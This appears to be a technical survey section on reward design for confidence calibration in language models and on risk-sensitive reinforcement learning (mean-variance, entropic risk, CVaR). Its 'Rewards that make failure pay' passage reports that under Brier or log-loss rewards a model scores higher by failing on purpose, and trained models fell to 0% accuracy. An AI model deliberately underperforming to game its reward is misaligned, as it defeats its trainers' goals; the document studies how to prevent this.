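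In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect rewards for stated confidence with penalties for errors. A model can be scored on a large set of quizzes, each with its own confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. If the model states a confidence q, it answers in every quiz with a threshold below q and abstains in the others. A weighted average of its scores is then a reward for stated confidence, and weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore covers all the thresholds, rather than the single one that a three-valued reward teaches the model to recognise.

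Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several paragraphs, and on mathematics problems with numerical answers. For the HotpotQA training, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to some questions were uncertain. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec found to cause overconfidence. The table again gives calibration error over ten bands of confidence.

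| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
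| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the correctness-only model was never trained to state its confidence. When asked for a figure, it nearly always gave one above 90%. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first barely helped, reducing its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. A stronger baseline used a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first model's answers, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks. A developer willing to run two models can therefore get much of the benefit without changing the reward.

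### Rewards that make failure pay

Small changes to the reward formula can destroy accuracy. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 13 different rewards. In the table, log loss means ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The second and third columns give the average reward when the model tries to answer correctly and reports its confidence honestly. A model that fails on purpose and reports a confidence near zero earns about 0 under every reward listed.

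| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 60% chance | Accuracy, HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Accuracy, HotpotQA-Modified, hard | Accuracy, DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Log loss only | −0.61 | −0.67 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log loss | −0.31 | −0.07 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
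| Correctness + twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

Take a question that the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly. Under the Brier score alone, an honest attempt earns

0.3 × −(1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × −(0.3)² = −0.147 − 0.063 = −0.21

A nonsense answer given with zero confidence is certain to be wrong and therefore perfectly calibrated, so it earns 0. An honest attempt averages −0.21, so the model scores higher by failing on purpose. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raises the honest attempt's average by 0.3, to 0.09, which makes it the better choice.

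With log loss, a one-point bonus for correctness can still leave a correct answer with a lower reward than a wrong one. At 10% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30, while a wrong answer earns ln 0.9 = −0.11. Tan and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem when a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. The Brier penalty is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 always offsets it, but log loss has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus can offset it at every confidence.

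When the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier score, an attempt with honestly stated confidence breaks even, with an expected reward of zero, at a 50% chance of success. If log loss is subtracted instead, the break-even chance is about 65%. The accuracies on HotpotQA-Modified, a version with some source paragraphs missing, fit these figures. Log loss lowers accuracy more, and both rewards lower it proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. A developer might miss the losses on hard questions if overall accuracy were still rising. On ordinary HotpotQA, accuracy stayed near 65% with both rewards, compared with 66% when training rewarded only correctness.

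Damani and colleagues had found the problem less severe. Training with correctness plus log loss also failed completely in a small guessing game, but on HotpotQA it still reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for RLCR. They used a larger model than Tan and colleagues, and suggest that both model size and data affect whether the failure appears. When they trained with the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero, as it did for Tan and colleagues.

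A smaller weight can also make log loss safe. With a weight of about 0.19, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence above 1/203, and a trainer can enforce this limit by rounding lower confidences up. Accuracy stayed close to the level reached with a correctness-only reward.

A reward that never favours failure may still give a weak incentive to improve. Under RLCR, raising the chance of success on a hard question from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded. One of Tan and colleagues' other rewards adds about half as much as RLCR in this range. It satisfies their condition, yet accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%, possibly in part because the incentive is weak.

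For similar reasons, Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. They used a weight of 2 on the same mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model refuse. The share of questions it would answer at the cut-off rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. These runs do not show that confidence written in words would work as well, because a small linear model estimated the confidence from the language model's internal state.

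Safe rewards also differ in which mistakes they punish more. Under RLCR, a model loses (q − p)² whether its stated confidence is too high or too low. Tan and colleagues built some rewards that are more lenient towards overconfidence and others that are more lenient towards underconfidence. In most of their tests, the trained models leaned towards the error that was punished less.

### What each repair costs

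A three-valued reward reduces coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and some of the answers it withholds would have been right. This loss is larger on unfamiliar, difficult questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, Qwen without documents answered 13.2% of questions correctly after binary training but only 3.6% after TruthRL training on CRAG. Its error rate was also far lower after TruthRL training, at 5.3% compared with 84.8%, so a user who mainly wants to avoid errors would still prefer that version. On GSM8K's school word problems, however, the TruthRL-trained Llama model abstained only 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

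The model also learns only one threshold, so a deployer who wants a different penalty may have to retrain it. Damani and colleagues also warn that abstaining reduces exploration, because a model that abstains on hard problems during training stops attempting them and may never learn to solve them.

RLCR keeps full coverage during training and lowers accuracy on the trained task by at most about a point. On other tasks, its accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of correctness-only training when the models were trained on HotpotQA, and 1.6 points lower when they were trained on mathematics. The written analysis of uncertainty lengthens the average HotpotQA response from 92 to 249 tokens. Omitting the analysis at inference cuts this to 113 tokens but raises the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

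To improve the model's uncertainty analysis, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 examples of such analysis before RLCR training on mathematics. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

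The main weakness of stated confidence is that it transfers poorly to new tasks. RLCR's calibration error on such tasks was still 0.21 to 0.25, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. A deployer can choose any cut-off without retraining, but its reliability depends on how accurate the stated confidence is. With a penalty of 4.5, an answer with a stated confidence of 90% clears the threshold of 82%. If such answers are right only 70% of the time, they lose an average of 0.65 points each, and abstaining would have been better.

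## Penalising variance and using exponential utility

A penalty for wrong answers requires someone to decide which outcomes count as wrong. A factory controller or a trading agent earns a graded return instead, and its designer may simply want that return to vary less between episodes. The oldest way to achieve this leaves the rewards alone and changes what the agent maximises:

J = E[G] − λ Var(G)

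This is the mean-variance objective, and λ is now the amount subtracted from the expected return for each unit of variance. Harry Markowitz introduced the idea in 1952 for choosing investments. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the version for learning agents as a sequential generalisation of his theory, and value it because a single number controls the trade-off.

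In the first section's choice between a certain £5 and an even chance of £11 or nothing, the means differ by 0.5 and the variances by 30.25, so the agent takes the £5 for any λ above about 0.017. The right λ depends on the units. If the designer switches from pounds to pence, the means are multiplied by 100 and the variances by 10,000, so λ must be divided by 100 to keep the same choices.

### Why one episode is not enough

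Write S for the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make an episode's actions more probable. (It is the sum of the gradients of their log-probabilities.) The gradient of the mean return is E[G S], so a trainer can estimate it from a single episode by multiplying G by S. The variance equals E[G²] − E[G]², and its gradient is

∇Var(G) = E[G² S] − 2 E[G] E[G S]

The last term is a product of two averages, which the trainer cannot estimate from a single episode. If the trainer uses the same episode for both, the expression becomes G²S − 2G²S = −G²S. The penalty changes sign, and training now maximises E[G] + λE[G²], which rewards a wider spread of returns. With λ = 0.1, the certain £5 would score 7.5 instead of 5, and the gamble would score 11.55 instead of 2.475.

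Two independent episodes solve the problem, because the trainer can take the return from one and G S from the other. In batch training, the trainer can pair each episode's G S with the average return of the others. This is harder when the agent has to estimate the variance from each state it visits, because it would need to go back to the same state and sample another episode from there.

In 2012, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor used a running estimate m of the mean return instead. After each episode, their approach makes two updates:

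m ← m + a (G − m)

θ ← θ + b [G − λ(G² − 2mG)] S

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. The step size b is much smaller than a, so the policy changes slowly enough for m to stay close to the mean under the current policy. This is called a two-timescale method. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh extended it to discounted rewards in 2013.

Later methods often train a separate network, called a variance critic, to predict the variance from each state. Panda and colleagues note that this network requires more memory and computation, adds settings to tune, and introduces errors in the variance estimate that affect the policy.

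Another solution uses an auxiliary variable. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number y, and the best y is the mean. Maximising the mean-variance objective is therefore the same as choosing both a policy and a number y to maximise

E[G − λ(G − y)²]

With y fixed, this is a single average that the trainer can estimate from one episode. The trainer alternates between setting y to the current mean and improving the policy. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson's mean-variance policy iteration (2021) applies this method to individual rewards, replacing each reward r with r − λr² + 2λyr, so any standard learning algorithm can improve the policy.

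Alternating in this way can get stuck. Suppose λ is 0.2, and the agent can choose a sure 0 or a sure 10 but currently always takes the 0. Then y = 0, and the sure 10 scores 10 − 0.2 × 10² = −10. The agent keeps taking 0, even though always taking 10 would have no variance.

Policy gradients can fall into the same trap. If the agent takes the 10 with probability p, its objective is

10p − 0.2 × 100p(1 − p) = −10p + 20p²

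which falls until p reaches 25%. An agent that starts below 25% will therefore unlearn the better action. Both actions have certain payoffs, so the penalty falls entirely on the agent's own exploration. In this example, training without the penalty first would avoid the trap.

*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) studies the auxiliary variable y in planning with a known model. Xia and Yu prove that the best achievable score, plotted against y, consists of pieces of parabolas and can have several peaks. In the example above, the peaks are at y = 0 and y = 10, and the pieces meet at y = 2.5. A first guess above 2.5 leads to the right answer. They also prove that their algorithm finds the global optimum if the states and actions form suitable continuous ranges and affect the rewards and the next state linearly.

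### Punishing good surprises

Suppose someone offers the agent a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9. At λ = 0.2 the ticket scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the agent prefers a sure 0. Refusing is a mistake, because the ticket can never leave the agent with less than 0.

The auxiliary form of the objective shows why this happens. With y set to the ticket's mean of 1, a losing ticket scores 0 − 0.2 × 1² = −0.2 and a winning one scores 10 − 0.2 × 9² = −6.2, so winning counts as worse than losing. More generally, once a return is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, increasing it further lowers its score. At λ = 0.2, that threshold is 2.5 above the mean.

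The same flaw can make an agent seek losses. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, credit Mannor and Tsitsiklis with pointing out in 2011 that an agent with an unexpectedly large reward may try to lose some of it to keep the variance small. Suppose the agent has to hold the ticket but can throw money away after a win. If it plans to keep w of the 10, its objective is

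0.1w − 0.2 × 0.09w²

which is highest at w = 2.78. The best plan is to destroy 7.22 of the winnings.

The agent would abandon this plan if it reconsidered after winning. Nothing random remains at that point, so the variance of the remaining reward is zero and the agent would keep all 10. Economists call this time inconsistency. The designer can make the agent stick to a plan that destroys money, or let it replan and accept that its behaviour no longer maximises the original objective.

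Time inconsistency also makes the problem harder to solve. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and relies on the best choice in a state not depending on how the agent got there. Under a variance penalty, the best choice does depend on the agent's earlier rewards, because they affect how far the final total will be from the mean. Xia and Yu restore dynamic programming by adding the gap between y and the total earned so far to the state. Each reward reduces the gap, and the agent receives a penalty of λ times the squared gap at the end. This makes the problem much larger, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed that finding the exact best policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

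Penalising variance can also lead an agent to turn down a larger guaranteed reward. In an example by Vadori and colleagues, the environment moves at random between two equally likely states, whatever the agent does. The agent can take 2 or 4 in the first state, and 10 or 8 in the second. Always taking the larger reward averages 7 per step, with a variance of 9. Taking 4 and 8 averages 6, with a variance of 4. Once λ exceeds 0.2, the agent chooses 8 over 10 in the second state, although both rewards are guaranteed.

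Now suppose the 4 and the 8 also carry random noise. A policy that always takes 2 or 10 has the same mean of 6 and a variance of 16, and it never earns less than 2 on any step. The noisy policy can lose any amount if the noise has no lower limit. It still has the lower variance, and so looks safer, if the noise variance is below 12.

### Penalising individual steps or surprises

One way to address these problems is to penalise variation between individual rewards. The penalty is λ times the squared difference between each reward and the average reward per step, summed over all steps. Standard recursive methods work once the average is known, and an unusually large past reward gives the agent no reason to seek later losses. Mean-variance policy iteration uses this penalty.

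However, steady rewards within an episode are different from a steady total. An agent that always earns 0 for nine steps and then 10 on the tenth has a return with no variance. Its average reward is 1 per step, so the squared distances from that average add up to 9 × 1² + 9² = 90, and at λ = 0.2 the episode scores 10 − 18 = −8. This penalty is a serious drawback for outcome-only rewards, because they always arrive at the end of the episode.

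Per-step variance also ignores correlation between rewards at different steps. Suppose each of ten steps gives a reward of +1 or −1. If a separate fair coin flip decides each reward, the return has a variance of 10. If one flip decides all ten, the variance is 100, but the per-step penalty is the same. For an episode of T steps, the variance of the return is at most T² times the per-step variance, and the single flip reaches this limit.

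Vadori and colleagues instead penalise only surprises, meaning differences between the reward at each step and its expected value given the current state and action. The running total of these differences is a martingale, a process whose next change averages zero whatever has happened so far. They do not penalise the remaining variation, which comes from moving between states whose average rewards differ.

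This fixes the example with two states, where the rewards contain no surprises and the agent always takes the larger one. It also removes the agent's reason to destroy winnings, since doing so cannot undo a surprise. In a portfolio test, Vadori and colleagues found that an ordinary variance penalty made the agent invest less in both the risky and the riskless asset as the penalty grew, while their own penalty reduced only the risky investment.

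The agent still refuses the lottery ticket because the chance of winning gives the payment a variance of 9. The penalty also depends on how the designer divides the task into steps. Suppose the draw moves the agent to a winning or losing state and the payment follows one step later. The payment is then fully predictable when it arrives, so the penalty is zero. An agent could likewise incur no penalty for a gamble that may lead to a state where a huge loss is certain.

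### Exponential utility

With an exponential utility function, the certainty equivalent of the return becomes

ρ(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

This is entropic risk. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, use this form, in which a negative β makes the agent risk-averse, a positive β makes it risk-seeking, and values near zero bring it close to the plain mean. For small β,

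ρ(G) ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var(G)

so β = −0.4 corresponds to a variance penalty of λ = 0.2. The lottery ticket is then worth

−2.5 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻⁴) = 0.26

and the agent takes it over a sure 0. This holds for every β, because improving one outcome of a gamble never lowers its entropic value. A more cautious agent values the ticket closer to zero, but never below it.

The two-term approximation gives −0.8 for the same ticket. The first term it omits is β²/6 times the third central moment, which measures lopsidedness and is positive when the large deviations from the mean are upward. For the ticket, this term adds 1.92. The approximation is exact for normally distributed returns, but it can be badly wrong when rare outcomes lie far from the mean.

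Entropic risk also allows planning one step at a time, as Howard and Matheson showed in 1972. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the value of a state depends only on the next reward R and the next state s′:

V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(R + V(s′)))]

Under exponential utility, past winnings multiply the expected utility of every option by the same factor, so they don't affect later choices, and the agent has no reason to destroy a windfall or abandon its plan. This depends on leaving later rewards undiscounted, because with a discount factor in front of V(s′), the recursion no longer gives exactly the entropic risk of the discounted total.

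The table compares the four objectives at λ = 0.2 and β = −0.4, with the per-step penalties added up over the episode.

| Objective | Ticket that pays at once | Ticket with the draw one step before payment | Nine steps of 0, then a sure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the return | −0.8 | −0.8 | 10 |
| Per-step variance | −0.8 | −0.9 | −8 |
| Variance of surprises | −0.8 | 1 | 10 |
| Entropic risk | 0.26 | 0.26 | 10 |

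Despite these good properties, exponential utility is extremely sensitive to large losses. At β = −0.4, it values a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 at about −65, whereas a variance penalty of 0.2 values it at about −0.002. The first figure may suit a catastrophic loss, but it would make an agent too cautious to act if the loss were bearable. This value is also hard to learn from experience, since an agent that has not yet seen the loss would estimate the gamble's value at zero.

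### Keeping the exponential within range

Exponentiating returns also causes numerical problems. At β = 1, a return of 100 becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, too large for the 32-bit floating-point numbers that neural networks commonly use. At β = −1, it becomes about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

Granados and Pacheco demonstrated the problem on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained a network to predict the exponential of the return, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The network's estimates and gradients nearly vanished for negative β and became enormous for positive β. The agent learned the best policy for only one of the four values.

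Their solution is an actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside a network that estimates values (the critic). The critic stores the logarithm x of its estimate. When training pulls the estimate towards a target with logarithm y, the update contains the unstable factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). Granados and Pacheco rewrite it as

exp(x + max(x, y)) × f

where f always lies between −1 and 1, so only the first part can explode or vanish. They shift its exponent by the largest value in the current batch (or the smallest, for negative β) and then clip the result to between −5 and 5. With these changes, the agent learned the best policy on CartPole in all four settings.

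The clipping limits how closely the method follows entropic risk. Within a batch, the first part of the factor can be at most e⁵ (about 148) times larger for one sample than for another, even where the exact formula would give a disaster billions of times more weight. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their method may still be unstable in some settings and that β needs tuning for each task.

The first experiment tested the effect of β on a 10-by-10 grid, without a neural network. Each move gave a reward of −1, falling off a cliff gave −10 and ended the episode, and 20% of moves went in a random direction. Agents with negative β took a longer path away from the cliff, while those with positive β walked along its edge. At β = −10, the estimates exploded and the agent couldn't reach its destination.

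They then tested the full method on three simulated robots, each with an area where the rewards were very noisy. Over ten runs per task, the agent learned to avoid the noisy area and earned more reward than an earlier exponential actor-critic on every robot. Its final performance was similar to mean-variance policy iteration's on two robots and better on the third, the four-legged Ant.

These tests provide little evidence of how much reward an agent gives up by avoiding risk. The noise averaged zero, and the robots could also earn rewards by running the other way, so avoiding the noise did not have to reduce their reward much. The three competing methods were also risk-averse, so the comparison doesn't show how much more a risk-neutral agent would have earned.

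### What a steadier return costs

Panda and colleagues penalise the spread in the agent's own value estimates, without using a variance critic. One version, random scaling, measures how far each estimate is from its running average. The other, the bootstrap, keeps ten copies of the estimates, updates each copy on a random half of the agent's experience, and measures how much the copies differ.

Neither quantity is the variance of the return. Disagreement between copies mostly reflects what the agent doesn't know, as in the trick coin example in the first section, and can disappear even if the rewards stay random. Panda and colleagues prove that training converges as long as the penalty stays bounded, however inaccurate it is, so their proof doesn't guarantee that the final policy's return has low variance.

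Panda and colleagues' first test was a 12-by-12 grid with a reward of 50 at the goal and noisy rewards in a central area. With random scaling and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the mean stayed between roughly 35 and 40. They put the loss of mean return at less than 5%. In a continuous version of the task, the variance fell by 40 to 50% with a similar mean return.

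The experiments were designed so that caution would reduce the return only slightly. The noisy rewards had the same average as the rewards elsewhere, so avoiding them only delayed reaching the goal. Each step reduced the goal's value by 1%, so a four-step detour reduced it by about 4%. In the comparisons between actor-critic methods, Panda and colleagues also chose each coefficient to give the lowest variance with at most a 5% loss of mean, so the selection rule itself kept the loss small.

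Their second test simulated the production of superconducting wire. They fitted a model to 58,240 sensor readings from a real production line and let the agent adjust a heater's current and voltage. The reward depended on how much current the wire could carry. They added noise that increased near the heater's limits and after abrupt changes. The table gives the results for random scaling, with variances calculated from the reported standard deviations.

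| Penalty coefficient | Mean return | Variance of return | Mean given up | Mean given up per unit of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 46.0 | – | – |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 6.4 | 2.25 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 6.4 | 1.81 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 17.3 | 0.80 | 0.028 |

Panda and colleagues highlight a penalty coefficient of 0.01, which removed 86% of the variance and lowered the mean return by 3.8%. The average current that the wire could carry fell by 6.3%, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes. A coefficient of 0.1 gave the same variance with a higher mean return and average current. A coefficient of 1 lost the least mean return per unit of variance removed, and no other setting had both a higher mean and a lower variance, although Panda and colleagues describe it as counter-productive. Larger penalties did not steadily reduce the variance, perhaps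 because the penalty measures something other than that variance.

The results for the bootstrap version are less encouraging. A coefficient of 0.1 cut the standard deviation of the return by 44%, but a coefficient of 0.01 raised it from 4.48 to 5.55. With the penalty switched off, both versions should be essentially the same algorithm, but the standard deviation was 6.78 in the random-scaling runs and 4.48 in the bootstrap runs. Random scaling's best standard deviation, 2.52, is only 44% below the lower baseline, instead of the reported 63%.

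Xia and Yu's tests avoid this kind of noise because their algorithm plans with a known model. One test reproduces a classic investment problem with three risky assets and a riskless one that grows by 4% in each of four periods. The investor starts with wealth of 1 and can borrow freely. At λ = 2, the best plan gives a mean final wealth of 10.1, compared with 1.17 from the riskless asset alone, and their formula implies a variance of 2.24. Doubling λ to 4 would halve the gain over the riskless asset and quarter the variance, lowering mean wealth by 4.5 and variance by 1.7. The problem has no optimal risk-neutral plan for comparison, because an investor who ignores risk could always raise the mean by borrowing more.

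Their inventory problem does allow that comparison. A manager orders stock over ten periods with random demand of 0 to 10 units. Each unit demanded brings in 4 and each unit ordered costs 2, with charges of 1 for each unit left over and 3 for each unit short. With no starting stock and λ = 2, the best plan has a mean return of 54.4 and a variance of 67. Without the penalty, the mean is about 71 and the variance is about 400. The penalty therefore lowers the mean by 24% and the variance by about 83%.

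The algorithm sometimes stopped at a local optimum when the manager started with five or more units, though these solutions scored almost as well as the best one. The optimal scores show the windfall problem. A manager who starts with ten free units expects to earn 74.0, which is 19.6 more than one who starts with none. But the variance nearly doubles to 132, and the mean-variance score falls from −80.3 to −189.3. A manager who starts with one unit gets the highest score, −79.0. If the manager with ten free units could destroy stock before the first period, the best plan would be to destroy nine of them.

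## Training on the worst outcomes

A designer who mainly fears bad outcomes can leave the good ones out of the objective. Suppose ten episodes of a task, sorted from worst to best, give these returns:

−12, −4, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 17

Their mean is 4. The designer picks a fraction α of episodes to worry about, here 0.2, which means the worst two. The value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of that group, −4. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average within the group, (−12 − 4)/2 = −8. For returns that vary continuously, the definition is

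CVaR(G) = E[G | G ≤ VaR(G)]

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and smaller values make the agent more cautious.

VaR ignores how bad the worst episodes are. If the −12 were −1,200, VaR would still be −4, while CVaR would fall to −602. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) says that VaR can also jump when an agent's estimate of the odds is slightly off. It proposes averaging the quantiles just below the chosen one. Extending that average down to the worst outcome gives CVaR.

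Improving an outcome never lowers CVaR, so it avoids the main flaw of a variance penalty. But it also doesn't reward good outcomes. Raising the best return from 17 to 1,000 leaves CVaR at −8, and a free lottery ticket that pays 10 one time in ten is worth nothing at α = 0.2. An agent choosing between a certain £5 and a 50% chance of £11 takes the £5 at any α below about 0.92.

### From the definition to a gradient

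In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the highest value that the following expression can reach as y varies:

y − (1/α) E[max(y − G, 0)]

With y = 5, four of the ten episodes fall short, by 17, 9, 4 and 2. The average shortfall over all ten is 3.2, so the expression equals 5 − 3.2/0.2 = −11. With y = −4, only the worst episode falls short, by 8, and the expression equals −4 − 0.8/0.2 = −8. No other y gives a higher value, and setting y to the VaR always maximises the expression, though other values may do so too. Once y is fixed, the agent only has to estimate a plain average, as with the auxiliary variable in the previous section. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) uses this form to estimate CVaR, and its agent optimises the expected total while keeping CVaR within a limit.

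Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a policy gradient for CVaR itself. Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
2. Take the return at position αN from the bottom as the estimate v of the VaR.
3. For each episode with a return of v or less, multiply G − v by S, the direction that makes the episode's actions more probable.
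4. Add up the results, divide by αN and move the policy's parameters that way.

An ordinary policy gradient can use any constant as its baseline, but here the baseline v must be the VaR because the tail must always contain a fraction α of the probability. If the policy makes a terrible episode less likely, an episode from the edge of the tail takes its place, so the gain is the difference between the two returns. Tamar and colleagues show that running an ordinary policy gradient on the worst episodes without this baseline can give an arbitrarily large error.

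In the ten-episode example, v is −4. The worst episode gets a weight of −8 and the second-worst gets zero, so one episode in ten determines the whole update. The weights are never positive, so training only discourages what the agent did in bad episodes, much like the negative-only training of language models described earlier.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, where clearing four lines at once scored 16 times as much as clearing one. They set α to 0.05 and used 1,000 episodes per update. The CVaR policy had a lower average score than a policy trained with ordinary policy gradients, but it did better in its worst games. It avoided building deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points if the right piece arrives but let the stack rise in the meantime.

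Learning is slow because only the worst episodes count. With α = 0.01 and 200 episodes, the tail holds two episodes, and the one at its edge has a weight of zero, so the agent learns from only one. Importance sampling helps by drawing bad episodes more often than they occur naturally and correcting for the changed odds. In the Tetris test at α = 0.01, it more than doubled the speed of convergence.

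### Blindness to success

Sometimes the method doesn't learn at all. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues demonstrated this in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard imposes a random penalty, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 points.

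The penalty for crossing the zone averages only 6.4 points, so the short route has the best mean return. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the penalty averages about 76 points. For an agent optimizing for those worst cases, wandering and losing 32 points is better than crossing, and taking the long route around the guard is better still.

The agent trained with the CVaR gradient didn't learn to take the long route. In most updates, every episode in the worst 5% had missed both the guard and the target, so each had a return of exactly −32. The VaR was then also −32, so G − v was zero for every episode in the tail and the policy didn't change. In some batches the agent took the long route in as many as half of the episodes, but none of these were used in the calculation. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

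They call a group of equal returns at the bottom a tail barrier, and prove that a barrier wider than α is very hard to escape. If a fraction B of episodes share the worst return, the chance of any escape within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(B − α)²)

For example, if a quarter of all episodes share the worst return, a batch of 400 contains about 100 of them. With α = 0.05, the update is zero unless fewer than 20 episodes in the batch have that return. The chance of that happening even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make a nonzero update less likely, because the exact gradient is zero and a bigger sample estimates it more accurately. Outcome-only rewards are especially prone to tail barriers because every failure scores the same.

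Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a schedule that starts training at α = 1, where every episode counts, and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. The second is a sampler that, after each batch, makes the conditions that produced the lowest returns more common in the next batch. In the maze, it raises the chance of a guard and the size of the fee. A fifth of the episodes keep the original odds, in case the agent's weak points change.

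In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training combined the sampler with a gradual lowering of α. Lowering α gradually without the sampler let the optimiser learn from successful episodes, but the guard had too little effect on training and the agent learned the short route. With the sampler alone, the optimiser still did not learn from successful episodes.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds without hitting it. The car chose a manoeuvre 20 times per episode and braked hard with a probability of 0.002 each time, so about 4% of episodes included an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept further back from the car and avoided the rare accidents the risk-neutral agent had. The plain CVaR gradient did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR.

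The third test involved assigning servers to user requests that occasionally surged. The risk-neutral agent ran four servers by default and responded slowly during surges, while the plain CVaR agent ran eight at all times. CeSoR ran five and added more when needed, which improved the tail and lowered the mean less than running eight did.

These results show that poor optimisation can cause much of the performance loss that seems to come from caution. But they depend on the trainer controlling how often dangerous conditions occur. That is easy in a simulator, but on a live system the trainer must know in advance which conditions matter and be able to reproduce them.

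### Using the good episodes too

Later methods try to use every episode without such control. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all episodes but lowers any return above the VaR to the VaR. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, because for a fixed y, maximising the expression is the same as maximising the average of min(G, y).

With a cap of 1, the ten returns become −12, −4 and eight 1s, with a mean of −0.8. The advantages are then −11.2, −3.2 and eight of +1.8. Training now reinforces the actions taken in the good episodes, though an episode that earned 17 counts no more than one that earned 1. Because the cap limits gains, it discourages gambles, whereas the faulty reward that counted losses as zero favoured them.

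This method can still fail when there is a tail barrier. If the cap equals the barrier, all the capped returns are the same and the policy again learns nothing. Setting a minimum for the cap prevents this, but *Return Capping* reports that some environments are sensitive to the minimum chosen.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two other attempts from 2024. Kim and Min train a network to predict the probability that an episode will end up in the tail, and multiply each reward by it. Another method mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, which works mainly when risk-averse and risk-neutral policies would choose the same action in most states.

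Luo and Delage's method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles at levels from 0 to α. They mix the usual CVaR gradient with a gradient for those quantiles. Both terms optimize the same CVaR, but the agent can learn the quantiles step by step from all its data. They report much better sample efficiency than with the CVaR gradient alone.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

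An agent can learn a quantile of its returns by adjusting an estimate after each sample. For the 0.2 quantile, a return above the estimate raises it by 0.2 of a step, and a return below lowers it by 0.8 of a step. Good episodes therefore contribute to the estimate as well as bad ones, and the adjustments balance when 20% of returns fall below it.

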